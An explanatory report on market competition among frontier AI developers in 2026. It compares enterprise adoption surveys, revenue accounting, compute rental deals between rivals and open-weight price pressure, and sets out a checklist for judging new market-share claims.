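# Competition between frontier AI developers: enterprise sales, flagship models, training compute and open-weight releases

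## The companies and what they compete for

Frontier developers are companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. Almost all of them are American or Chinese. They sell much the same product, access to a model that can write, reason, program and carry out long tasks on a computer. They compete to win business customers, build the best model, secure computing capacity ("compute"), and attract the programmers who build on models that anyone can download.

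OpenAI makes the GPT models and ChatGPT. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's finance chief, Friar (2026), listed its sources of income: consumer and workplace subscriptions, advertising on a free tier, and charges that rise with use. Anthropic, which makes Claude, relies far more on enterprise customers, who bring in roughly 80% of its revenue, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. Google DeepMind makes Gemini inside Google, and Meta Superintelligence Labs builds models inside Meta. Neither has to fund itself from its models' revenue, because its parent has an advertising business. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, is the former xAI, which merged with Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX in February 2026, according to Alderson (2026) in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder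 to beat than any single lab*, regards the contest at the very top as largely between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

The Chinese field is more crowded. Gul counts dozens of companies with competitive models. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, came out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models. Alibaba, a shopping and cloud-computing group, makes the Qwen models, and Moonshot AI makes Kimi. MiniMax makes language models, a video generator and Talkie, a companion-chat app. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, probably earns more from AI than any of these companies.

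Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* sorts the income of six leading firms into five streams: consumer apps, access to models, custom work for businesses and governments, licence fees, and indirect gains through cloud services and advertising. The mix can shift within months. Z.ai earned 73.7% of its 2025 revenue from installing models on clients' own systems, but only 13.5% of its revenue came from that work in the first half of 2026, according to Zhang's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%*, a Chinese account of Epoch AI's research.

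### Training, tokens and weights

A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a program that uses them to turn one text into another. Training is the long computation that sets those numbers, mostly by having the model predict text and adjusting the weights when it predicts badly. Inference is running the finished model to answer a request, which costs the developer money each time. Both use the same stock of chips, so a developer short of capacity has to choose between training its next model and serving its current customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research and training and half for serving users.

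Models read and write in tokens, fragments of text that average about three quarters of an English word. A customer's software sends requests to a model through an API, an interface that lets one program call another, and the developer usually bills by the token. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) listed prices per million output tokens of $50 for Anthropic's Fable, $15 for Moonshot's Kimi K3, $4.40 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and about 87 cents for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A 300-word reply takes about 400 tokens, so it costs two cents from Fable and about a thirtieth of a cent from DeepSeek. The difference is negligible for a single reply, but a company whose software writes 100 million tokens a month would pay $5,000 for Fable and about $87 for DeepSeek, before the separate charge for the text that the model reads.

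Anthropic and OpenAI keep their main models closed, meaning they don't release the weights, and customers can use the models only through the developer or a partner. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it, either for their own use or as a paid service for others. The download is free, but running the model takes chips and electricity. The developer may withhold its training data and code, and may attach conditions to the licence. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 on July 27, 2026, but a company that sells access to models and has, with its affiliates, more than $20 million in yearly revenue must sign a separate commercial agreement, as Zhang reports.

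Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Nvidia matter here as suppliers and investors, in addition to any models of their own. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, as Epoch AI notes, and rent it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and other cloud companies. Microsoft, Amazon and Google also resell developers' models to their cloud customers. Nvidia supplies chips to much of the industry, including developers in China. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* describes developers there as still reliant on Nvidia while they explore domestic alternatives. All four companies hold shares in Anthropic.

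### How the contests feed one another

Friar describes OpenAI's business as a flywheel: compute yields better models, better models make better products, products bring in revenue, and revenue buys more compute. As evidence, Friar compares OpenAI's compute, measured by the electric power it draws, with its annualised revenue. Compute grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, while revenue grew from $2 billion to $6 billion to more than $20 billion. Both roughly tripled each year, and three data points in each series are not enough to show which drove the other. Friar believes that more compute would have brought faster sales, but the figures would look the same if OpenAI had rented more machines in response to demand.

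Friar leaves out the effect of open-weight models, which push down the price a developer can charge and so reduce the money available for its next round of compute.

Anthropic's sales cover its current compute bill. The company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, by Epoch AI's count, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives its revenue for the quarter as $16.8 billion. Mowshowitz puts its commitments at roughly $800 billion, about twelve years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. This is less risky than it sounds, because the largest contracts run into the 2030s and revenue grew 45% in that one quarter, but the company is still betting on future growth.

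The cloud companies are also spending most of what they take in. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* reports that Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle together had free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, of $191 billion in 2025 and $14 billion in the first half of 2026. They also raised $163 billion through debt in those six months. As long as lenders and shareholders are willing to fund it, a developer can use far more compute than its customers pay for, so the developer with the most sales does not necessarily have the most compute.

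More compute has long produced better models, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) treats this as the main lesson of the past decade. Yet MiniMax and Z.ai are still competing, although Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than the two combined. One possible way to keep up is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer with many chips may also be unable to use them well. According to Constantin's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, SpaceX had trouble with mismatched chips and with delays in the links between its Colossus 1 data centre and its other sites. It could not make Colossus 1 work for Grok, so it rented the data centre to Anthropic.

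Better models should win more sales, and Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter is at most weak evidence that they do. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to a period when Claude compared less well with its rivals, but also mentions data-retention problems and a possible seasonal dip. Much work also doesn't need the best model. DoorDash, the delivery company, uses Kimi for what its technology chief calls "lower-level work". Fortune reported that Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, halved its AI spending by steering more of its staff to Kimi and GLM. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) acknowledges that a cheaper model can greatly widen access if it is good enough for the job.

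A developer that releases a model's weights is often the first to face pressure on prices. On August 26, 2026, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3-Flash and offered the model at half price on OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can choose among companies running the same model. According to Zhang, other hosts appeared within hours. There were 12 after a day and 26 by September 15, eight of them cheaper than Z.ai. In 20 days, Z.ai's share of the model's use on OpenRouter fell from 88% to 22%. Total use of the model grew by 17% over the same period, but Zhang reports that Z.ai's own volume fell by 70%.

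It is harder to tell whether the pressure reaches closed models. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% on July 30, three days after Moonshot released the K3 weights. OpenAI attributes the cut to its own cycle of efficiency and demand, and the dates alone cannot refute that. Not all Chinese developers aim for low prices, either. Zhou (2026) found in *The Price of Intelligence* that they had cut API prices by as much as 99% within six months, but that at least one was betting on frontier prices for frontier capability. In August, Chen (2026) reported in *Chinese AI firms shift toward monetization* that leading Chinese developers were raising prices and introducing commercial licences.

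### Rivals that supply and own one another

If a bank buys Claude through its Google Cloud account, Google may lose a sale of Gemini, but it also keeps a fee on the purchase, rents chips to Anthropic, and owns 13.4% of the company. Amazon, which has its own Nova models, owns 14.6%. Neither stake carries voting rights. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites these ownership figures from the final prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing on November 19, 2026.

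Anthropic has in turn committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. Sales through the cloud companies' marketplaces made up about 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic writes in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", and warns that they can see its prices and commercial terms on their platforms. Microsoft is also entitled to 20% of the revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, through 2030, according to The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion*.

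SpaceX's ties to its rivals are simpler, since it rents them computing capacity. Alderson recalls that in the spring of 2026 Anthropic was so short of capacity that its subscribers used up their allowances faster at peak hours. In May Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for most of Colossus 1. In June Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029 for about 110,000 Nvidia chips and related capacity, according to Huxiu's *SpaceX与Anthropic和谷歌签署超700亿美元算力租赁协议* (2026), which cites SpaceX's filing. The Google contract comes to about $30 billion over 33 months.

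Anthropic's first commitment was for only six months, and Musk described the deal as short-term. But in late November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* that SpaceX was making more than half its money from renting compute to the two companies. SpaceX, which owns Grok, therefore profits when the companies behind Claude and Gemini need more compute.

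Such ties complicate both the rivalry and any count of each company's chips. SpaceX owns Colossus 1 but Anthropic uses most of it, so the two companies' totals depend on whether chips are counted by owner or by user.

### Working out who is ahead

None of the four contests has an official ranking. To work out who leads one, a reader has to choose a measure, find its latest value, adjust for what it leaves out, and state how certain the ranking is.

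A common measure of developers' sales is run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue, usually one month's, scaled up to a year. For September 2026, Epoch AI estimates it at $11 billion for six Chinese firms together and $105 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *ByteDance Leads Six Chinese AI Firms in $11 Billion Annual Revenue Estimate* (2026). Both totals need correcting. The figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mainly cover sales of access to models and leave out other AI business, as Zhang points out, so the Chinese total is too low. The American total includes money that OpenAI and Anthropic pass on to their cloud partners.

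Even if the Chinese total were twice as high and the American total a fifth lower, the Americans would still lead by nearly four to one, with $84 billion against $22 billion. Their lead is therefore secure, although the ratio of ten to one is uncertain. Among the smaller companies, even the order is uncertain. Epoch AI puts DeepSeek at about $1 billion and MiniMax at about $800 million, whereas the Rhodium Group estimates in China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026) put DeepSeek at $500 million, behind MiniMax.

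## Finding out which developers businesses pay

Run-rate revenue combines payments from consumers, programmers and companies worldwide, so it can't show which developer a business is likely to choose. Payment records, surveys of executives, estimates of API spending and counts of tokens are more direct evidence, but their results differ on which developer is first. Most of the disagreement arises because they cover different buyers and purchases, though some of it is harder to explain.

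### Where the figures come from

The best-known payment records belong to Ramp, an American company that issues corporate cards and pays bills for businesses. Its software reads the merchant's name and the items on each receipt or bill. A client counts as an Anthropic customer in any month it pays Anthropic anything, so a $20 subscription counts the same as a million-dollar contract. Ramp says its index covers more than 85,000 American firms. The index leaves out free tools and employees' personal accounts, but it includes invoices, which account for most of the money that moves through Ramp, as well as small card purchases. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) gives the October 2026 results: 44.8% of clients paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI, 6.3% paid SpaceXAI, and 56.8% paid for AI of some kind.

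Surveys reach the large companies that often use other payment systems. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz commissioned a survey of 100 executives at companies with at least $500 million in yearly revenue, all in the Global 2000, a list of the world's largest public companies. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) published the results on January 30 in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*. Enterprise Technology Research (ETR) surveys about 500 respondents on which models their companies use and plan to keep using. SaaStr (2026) cites ETR's March figures from the Wall Street Journal.

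The technology news site VentureBeat runs a narrower survey, which asks companies which platform they mainly rely on to coordinate their AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out a task over many steps). *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026) describes the August wave, which had 169 qualifying respondents at organisations with 100 or more employees.

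Menlo Ventures, another venture capital firm, tries to estimate spending in dollars. *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025) explains the method in a footnote. Respondents report what share of their AI work runs on each model. Menlo weights the answers by the scale of each company's use, then checks the result against published financial figures. Because the estimate is based on workloads rather than bills, it could be wrong where one developer charges much more than another. Menlo questioned 495 American IT decision-makers for that edition in November 2025, according to Dubach's *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue*. It has since repeated the exercise for *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*. According to a Chinese news report, 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), the new sample was 400 decision-makers who control more than $4 billion of AI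 spending and were questioned in September.

Token counts come mainly from the OpenRouter marketplace. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) covers 3.13 quadrillion tokens and 209 billion requests from December 2025 to November 2026. These counts measure real traffic rather than survey answers, but they cover only one marketplace. They exclude whatever customers buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, as Tunguz points out in *Model release exhaustion*. Ramp has a second data set, drawn from clients that use its software to manage their token bills. It records both tokens and dollars, but Ramp warns that the sample doesn't represent all the AI spending on its platform.

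### One market, five rankings

The table compares the five sources. Menlo has two rows because people still cite its 2025 share figures, although newer ones have replaced them.

| Source | Buyers covered | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kharazian (Ramp), October 2026 | 85,000+ American firms | Firms that paid during the month | Anthropic 44.8%, OpenAI 40.6%, SpaceXAI 6.3% |
| Tully and colleagues (Menlo), November 2025 | 495 American decision-makers | API spending | Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% |
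| Menlo Ventures, September 2026 | About 400 American decision-makers | API spending | Anthropic 55%, OpenAI 31%, Google 9% |
| Wang and colleagues (Andreessen Horowitz), January 2026 | 100 executives at very large companies | Spending on models | OpenAI about 56% |
| SaaStr (ETR), March 2026 | About 500 respondents | Companies using a model and planning to continue | OpenAI 56%, Anthropic 48%, Google 40%, Grok 7% |
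| Marshall (VentureBeat), August 2026 | 162 organisations that named a main platform | Main agent platform | OpenAI 33%, Google 24%, Anthropic 11% |

OpenAI's figure is 56% in both surveys, but the surveys measure different things. In the Andreessen Horowitz survey, it is OpenAI's share of spending, so all other developers together have 44%. In ETR's survey, it is the share of companies that use OpenAI, and the four rates in that survey add up to 151% because a company can use several developers.

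Ramp's figures are adoption rates too. If 44.8% of clients pay Anthropic and 40.6% pay OpenAI, but only 56.8% pay any AI developer, then at least 28.6% must pay both (44.8 + 40.6 − 56.8), or at least half of the clients that pay for AI. For those firms, the adoption rate doesn't show which of the two gets more of the money.

Business spending on AI could easily be very lopsided. Suppose nine firms each pay OpenAI $20 a month and a tenth pays Anthropic $10,000. OpenAI would have 90% of the customers, but Anthropic would have 98% of the revenue. The real market is also concentrated, as Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses supply 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. Shares of tokens and revenue can differ too. Open-weight models handled 78% of the tokens on OpenRouter in the week of November 23, but closed models took nearly three-quarters of the dollars.

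### Who was asked

OpenAI's share is 27% in the 2025 Menlo estimate and about 56% in the Andreessen Horowitz survey, the widest gap in the table. Different units can't explain the gap, because both sources measure spending, and they were published less than two months apart.

Menlo and Andreessen Horowitz covered different buyers. Menlo's market includes start-ups that build products on the models. heise's *Changing of the guard* describes Menlo's mid-2025 edition as covering larger American companies and financially successful AI start-ups. Andreessen Horowitz left out start-ups that make AI coding tools, and Wang and colleagues say that shares among start-ups may look very different. This difference in coverage matters a good deal for Anthropic, which had an estimated 54% of the coding market in Menlo's 2025 figures, against 21% for OpenAI.

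The two results could both be right if very large companies made up a fairly small part of the market Menlo measured. If OpenAI received 56% of those companies' spending and nothing from anyone else, the large companies would have supplied at most 48% of that market (27 ÷ 56). If OpenAI also received a more realistic 15% of everyone else's spending, the large companies' share would be only about 29%. That is possible, because start-ups selling coding tools buy enormous numbers of tokens, but it is low for the world's largest companies. Some of the gap probably comes from differences in what the surveys covered. Menlo counted only API use in production in the United States, while the other survey asked about model spending in general and included companies in Europe, Asia and Australia.

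Ramp concedes in its *Spring 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026) that its clients are also more "tech-forward" than typical American firms. It found that 50.4% of them were paying for AI when the US government's estimate was 18.9%, although the government's figure comes from a survey question rather than payments. Within the index, adoption in September 2026 ranged from 33.0% in hotels and restaurants to 79.9% in the information sector. A sample with more restaurants would have lower rates for every developer, and their order might change.

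Ramp's data covers 85,000 firms, so it has almost no sampling error, and Anthropic's lead of about four points is real among Ramp's clients. A larger sample of those clients would not show whether the lead holds for American business as a whole.

### Purchases that leave no trace

Marshall notes that large companies often buy models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, on the same contract as their other cloud services. The bill then comes from the cloud company and may not show which developer made the model. This leaves a large gap in the data, since nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces. OpenAI and Google also sell through clouds, so it is hard to tell which developer Ramp's index undercounts most.

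Payment records also miss AI that companies get as part of their office software. ETR found that 40% of companies used Google's models in March, but Ramp found only 6.2% of firms paying Google for AI in July, according to IT之家's *7月美国AI消费* (2026). Kharazian cautions that some companies use Google's AI inside Google Workspace, its package of email and documents, and so make no separate AI payment that Ramp could count. The two samples also differ in company size, so bundling may not explain the whole difference, but a Google figure from payment records is close to useless as a measure of how many businesses use Gemini.

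Microsoft barely appears in the usual rankings but comes first in several surveys. Morning Consult's *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026), which surveyed 3,003 American managers and executives in July, found that Microsoft Copilot had the widest adoption. In the Andreessen Horowitz survey, more than 90% of companies had paid licences for Microsoft 365 Copilot, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast*. However, Copilot is an application, and a licence for it doesn't show which developer's model it uses. Copilot belongs in a ranking of who sells the most AI software to offices, but it is better left out of a ranking of frontier developers, with a note that part of their business comes through it.

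### Surveyors with a stake

Menlo, which owns shares in Anthropic, found Anthropic ahead, while Andreessen Horowitz, which owns shares in OpenAI, found OpenAI ahead. Wang and colleagues disclose the OpenAI shareholding before giving any results, and say it is why they compared their survey with outside data. That data included a panel of about 1,000 mid-sized and large companies run by the data firm Yipit, in which OpenAI was present at around 85% of companies and Anthropic at about 55%.

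That comparison provides some support, but Andreessen Horowitz also chose what to compare. ETR's survey is better support because neither investor ran it, and it also had OpenAI ahead among enterprises. Ramp's data independently support Menlo's result. In the week ending October 23, 2026, Anthropic received 60.5% of the token spending that Ramp tracks and OpenAI received 35.1%, not far from Menlo's 55% and 31%. So ownership is probably not why each company came first. It may still have influenced which buyers the investors chose to survey, and the arithmetic above suggests that this choice can be enough to change which company comes first.

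### Old waves and noisy ones

Between the 2025 and 2026 editions, Menlo's estimate of Anthropic's share rose by 15 points, while its estimate of Google's fell by 12, from 21% to 9%. People who still quote the 2025 figures are therefore giving Google more than twice its current estimated share. Google's sales may still have grown. Menlo estimates that total business spending on AI deployment grew 5.4-fold in that year. If API spending grew at the same rate, Google's API sales more than doubled.

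ETR's ranking may also be out of date. OpenAI's lead over Anthropic shrank from 41 points to 8 in the twelve months to March 2026. At that rate, it would have disappeared by the summer. This is an extrapolation, but it is a good reason not to treat the March order as the order in December. SaaStr's heading still gives OpenAI 62%, its peak in September 2025, although the text below it gives the current figure, 56%.

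VentureBeat's results are recent but unstable. Microsoft led in the April–May wave, Anthropic in June, Microsoft again in July and OpenAI in August, and Marshall links these changes to changes in the sample. In August, 53 of 162 organisations named OpenAI as their main platform and 39 named Google, a lead of about nine points. For a random sample of that size, the 95% margin of error on that lead would be roughly twelve points, so the order of the two is uncertain. OpenAI's lead over Anthropic was 22 points, with a margin of about ten, which is harder to attribute to chance. But the respondents volunteered, and these margins don't account for any bias that may have caused.

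The same caution applies to weekly token data, even when the counts are large. Anthropic's share of token spending in Ramp's sample was 51.3% in the week ending September 25 and 60.5% four weeks later. Since total spending grew by 8.9% between those weeks, Anthropic's sales in the sample must have risen by about 28% and OpenAI's fallen by about 14%. Yet Kharazian reports that for all of October, token spending grew by 2.1% for OpenAI and 0.5% for Anthropic. A few very large customers can shift a single week's figures, which may be all that happened here. A nine-point change between two selected weeks is weak evidence of a lasting shift in the market.

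Even Ramp's steadier adoption series is somewhat imprecise. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* put Anthropic's rate for August at 43.8%, but Ramp's dashboard later showed 43.5% for the same month. In June, Ramp also revised how it tracks individual vendors, according to *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*. A month-to-month change of a few tenths of a point is therefore not worth reporting as news.

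### Fable 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol

In Ramp's data for July 2026, which developer leads depends on the measure. That month, 43.5% of Ramp's clients paid Anthropic and 39.7% paid OpenAI. But Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, published in August, found that businesses spent about 75% as much on Anthropic's flagship model, Claude Fable 5, as on OpenAI's, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Fable made up 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of the dollars they spent there. Sol made up 25% of OpenAI's tokens and 23% of its dollars. These percentages have different bases and aren't directly comparable, but we can estimate the two developers' relative sales because Fable brought in 75% as much as Sol. If OpenAI's token sales in the sample were $100, Sol brought in $23 and Fable about $17. That $17 was 11.4% of Anthropic's sales, which therefore came to about $151. Anthropic sold roughly one and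 a half times as much as OpenAI overall, even though its flagship sold less.

The gap between the flagships is wider in tokens than in spending. Businesses spent three-quarters as much on Fable as on Sol, but Ramp puts Fable's price at about twice Sol's, so that money would have bought fewer than half as many tokens. Either company could therefore be called the leader, depending on the measure. Anthropic was slightly ahead in number of customers and well ahead in total token spending, while OpenAI was ahead in flagship spending and further ahead in flagship use.

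July was an unusual month for Fable. It returned on July 1 after a government order had taken it offline, and IT之家 reports that its price changed several times during the month. The clients in this sample are more technical than Ramp's usual ones, so Ramp thinks businesses in general used Fable even less. But the slow start continued into August. On August 25, Fortune's *Has corporate AI spend reached an inflection point* (2026) put Fable at 11% of companies' spending on Anthropic and described that share as stalled.

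Fortune kept the words "Anthropic spend", which readers need to interpret the percentages correctly. *Anthropic 領跑美國企業 AI 應用市場 佔比逾四成* (方, 2026), a Taiwanese news item, presents the same percentages as shares of all tokens and all spending. That would mean Sol earned twice as much as Fable (23% against 11.4%), when it actually earned about a third more.

### Checking a new claim

Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, recommends starting any comparison of adoption figures with who was measured, what counted, and when. The comparison there includes a McKinsey survey in which nearly nine in ten respondents reported regular AI use at their organisations, alongside Ramp's 55.9% for September. Both can be true, because a manager's report that some department uses AI is a much lower bar than a payment in a given month. Claims about individual developers call for two further checks, on missing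 purchases and on who owns the source, which makes five in all:

1. Find what the percentage is a percentage of: firms, dollars, tokens, or one developer's own sales. If the developers' figures add up to more than 100%, they are adoption rates.
2. Find out who the buyers are, and whether start-ups or very large companies are missing.
3. Ask which purchases would escape the count, above all those made through cloud companies and inside office software.
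4. Check the date of the data, look for a newer wave, and compare the gap with the source's margin of error or its usual revisions.
5. If the source owns shares in a developer, look for someone without a stake who measured the same thing.

In September 2026, weekly spending on OpenAI's models through OpenRouter passed spending on Anthropic's for the first time since February 2024. This doesn't show that OpenAI had overtaken Anthropic among businesses. OpenRouter's figures are in dollars, which is a suitable unit, but the buyers are developers and individual users, and Marshall notes that more than half of the use comes from outside the United States. The figures also exclude direct purchases and most large contracts. OpenAI's lead was based on one week of data, and Anthropic was still seven points ahead in Ramp's token data later that month.

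American businesses spend more on access to Anthropic's models than on any other developer's in autumn 2026, and OpenAI is second. Menlo and Ramp found the same order using different methods, and it is the most secure part of the ranking. The two companies are much closer in number of customers. Anthropic leads among Ramp's smaller and more technical clients, while OpenAI probably still reaches more large companies, based on ETR's March survey and VentureBeat's August survey, in which 75 of 168 organisations used OpenAI's agent platform and 45 used Anthropic's. Google is a distant third in API spending but close behind the leaders in surveys of use. SpaceXAI remains well behind all three in ETR's survey, though its adoption among Ramp's clients rose by 2.2 points in October.

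## Judging what business sales are worth: revenue, prices and switching

Anthropic now leads OpenAI in total revenue as well as in sales to American businesses, but it passed OpenAI in total revenue only in the second quarter of 2026. It was still ahead in the third. In 2025 OpenAI took in $13.07 billion and Anthropic nearly $4.6 billion. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* takes the OpenAI figure from press reports of the company's audited accounts.

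| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, April–June 2026 | $6.7 billion | $11.6 billion |
| Revenue, July–September 2026 | $10 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Third quarter multiplied by four | $40 billion | $68 billion |
| Run-rate revenue | $50 billion (end of September) | $47 billion (late May) |
| Adjusted operating margin, third quarter | −109% | 15% |

Most of these figures come from *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). Anthropic's second-quarter figure is from *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), and its run-rate is from *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (Futurum Group, 2026). The $16.96 billion replaces the $16.8 billion that circulated before Anthropic amended its stock-market filing on November 2. OpenAI, which has put off its listing until 2027, gave its results to investors on a call, and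 the press reported them. Anthropic's figures are somewhat more trustworthy because a company that misstates its revenue in a filing can face legal penalties.

### Run-rate and booked revenue

Booked revenue is what a company records in its accounts for a past period. Run-rate, or annualised, revenue can be much higher when sales are growing fast. Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, gave an annualised figure of more than $20 billion for 2025, which was over 50% higher than the revenue OpenAI booked that year.

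The same thing happened in September 2026, when OpenAI ended the third quarter with a run-rate of about $50 billion, though its revenue for the quarter multiplied by four was $40 billion. If the run-rate is September's revenue multiplied by twelve, OpenAI took in about $4.2 billion that month, after averaging $2.9 billion in July and August. Such a jump is possible, but scaling up an unusually good final week to a year could produce the same run-rate.

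OpenAI's run-rate in the table is slightly higher than Anthropic's, but Anthropic's figure is four months older, and the company's sales grew by 47% between the second and third quarters. It is safer to compare booked revenue for the same three months and to use run-rates only as a hint of what has happened since.

A run-rate also assumes that customers will keep buying at the same pace. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* that usage-based sales supplied 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, and that much of its revenue comes without long-term commitments.

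### Sales through cloud partners

When a customer buys $100 of Claude through Amazon's cloud marketplace, Anthropic books the full $100 as revenue and records Amazon's cut as a marketing cost, which is called gross counting. OpenAI uses net counting for some partner sales, booking only its own share. 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, a Chinese account of Reuters' reporting, says OpenAI told investors that gross counting inflated Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic replied that its method follows accounting rules because it sets the price and delivers the service, which makes it the "principal" in these sales.

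According to the filing, Anthropic sold about $2.16 billion through Amazon and Google in 2025 and paid them about $351 million, or 16 cents per dollar. Cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026), and about 44% over the first nine months. These shares imply about 40% for the third quarter, or $6.8 billion. At the 2025 rate, the partners would take about $1.1 billion of that, leaving Anthropic with $15.9 billion of the quarter's total revenue.

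Over nine months, the same calculation gives about $2.3 billion in fees. OpenAI is right that the method adds billions, but it doesn't determine which company ranks higher. Even without any marketplace sales, Anthropic would have had about $10.2 billion in revenue in the third quarter, roughly as much as OpenAI.

Converting OpenAI's revenue to Anthropic's method is harder because it requires knowing how much OpenAI's partners sold and how much they kept. Those partners would have had to keep about $7 billion in one quarter to close the gap. If OpenAI's $10 billion is the figure before Microsoft takes its 20%, OpenAI keeps about $8 billion, and Anthropic's lead is larger after payments to partners than before.

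### Business and consumer income

Friar said in November that businesses and consumers each supply half of OpenAI's revenue. Business sales had doubled in a quarter and consumer sales had grown by 20%, according to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元*. These statements are consistent with OpenAI's reported revenue. If each half was $5 billion in the third quarter, second-quarter sales were $2.5 billion to businesses and about $4.2 billion to consumers, which matches the $6.7 billion total OpenAI reported.

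If enterprise customers account for roughly 80% of Anthropic's sales, a share PitchBook (2026) also gives, its business sales would be about $13.6 billion in the third quarter, 2.7 times OpenAI's. The same method gives a ratio of 3.7 for the second quarter. OpenAI is therefore catching up in relative terms, although Anthropic's business sales grew by more in dollars, about $4.3 billion against $2.5 billion. The enterprise share is the least reliable of these figures, and it is easy to confuse with the 80% in the filing, which is the share of sales that are usage-based. The two shares differ because an individual programmer can pay by use and a company can buy subscriptions.

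OpenAI also spends far more than Anthropic to earn a dollar of revenue. In the third quarter, OpenAI spent $2.09 and Anthropic spent 85 cents, based on adjusted operating margin, which is operating profit as a share of revenue, leaving out items such as pay in shares. Anthropic's margin is still under pressure. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that compute rose from about 48% of its revenue in the second quarter to 58% in the third. *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026) attributes this partly to demand exceeding the company's plans, so that it had to buy capacity at short notice and at a premium.

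### Google, Microsoft and SpaceXAI

Sales of Gemini, Copilot and Grok are harder to isolate because each product belongs to a much larger company. Menlo's latest survey offers a rough guide for Google, whose share of American API spending is about a sixth of Anthropic's. Gemini's phone app earns very little. *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future*, by Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues, found that the app had over 60 million daily users in December 2025, each bringing in about 0.18 cents a day. That is about $40 million a year, excluding whatever Gemini earns for Google through search, advertising and office software.

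Cape Fear Advisors report that close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs for 2025 went to Microsoft. That was more than OpenAI received from all its customers. Adding the two companies' AI revenue together would therefore count some of the same money twice.

SpaceX's total is no better a guide to Grok's sales, because so much of it is rent paid by Anthropic and Google. The best evidence of SpaceXAI's business sales is its adoption rate among Ramp's clients, which doesn't show how much they spend.

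### A few firms pay for most of it

Ramp estimates that 1% of businesses supply 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, so a few buyers largely determine the totals. If those firms cut their spending by a quarter, revenue would fall by 20%, and the other 99% would have to double their combined spending to make up for it. The top spenders could well cut back together. Kharazian describes them as largely venture-funded companies in technology, finance and technical services, so a fall in start-up funding would affect many of them at once.

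In October 2026, the median firm in the top 1% spent $10,200 per employee on AI, while the median firm overall spent $16.32. PYMNTS's *Corporate America's Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI* (2026) reports July figures of $7,400 and $11.95. Both figures rose by a little under 40% in three months, so the typical firm kept pace in percentage terms. Kharazian's argument that spending is failing to spread beyond the heaviest users holds in dollars, where the increase was $2,800 per employee at the top and $4.37 at the typical firm.

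Spending is also concentrated by type of work. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the October spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Their spending has fallen since the summer, even though their use has risen. Customer service grew from 0.8% of the total in June to 13.3%. This is the best sign so far of a second large market, but Kharazian expects customer service teams to choose fast, cheap models over the most profitable ones.

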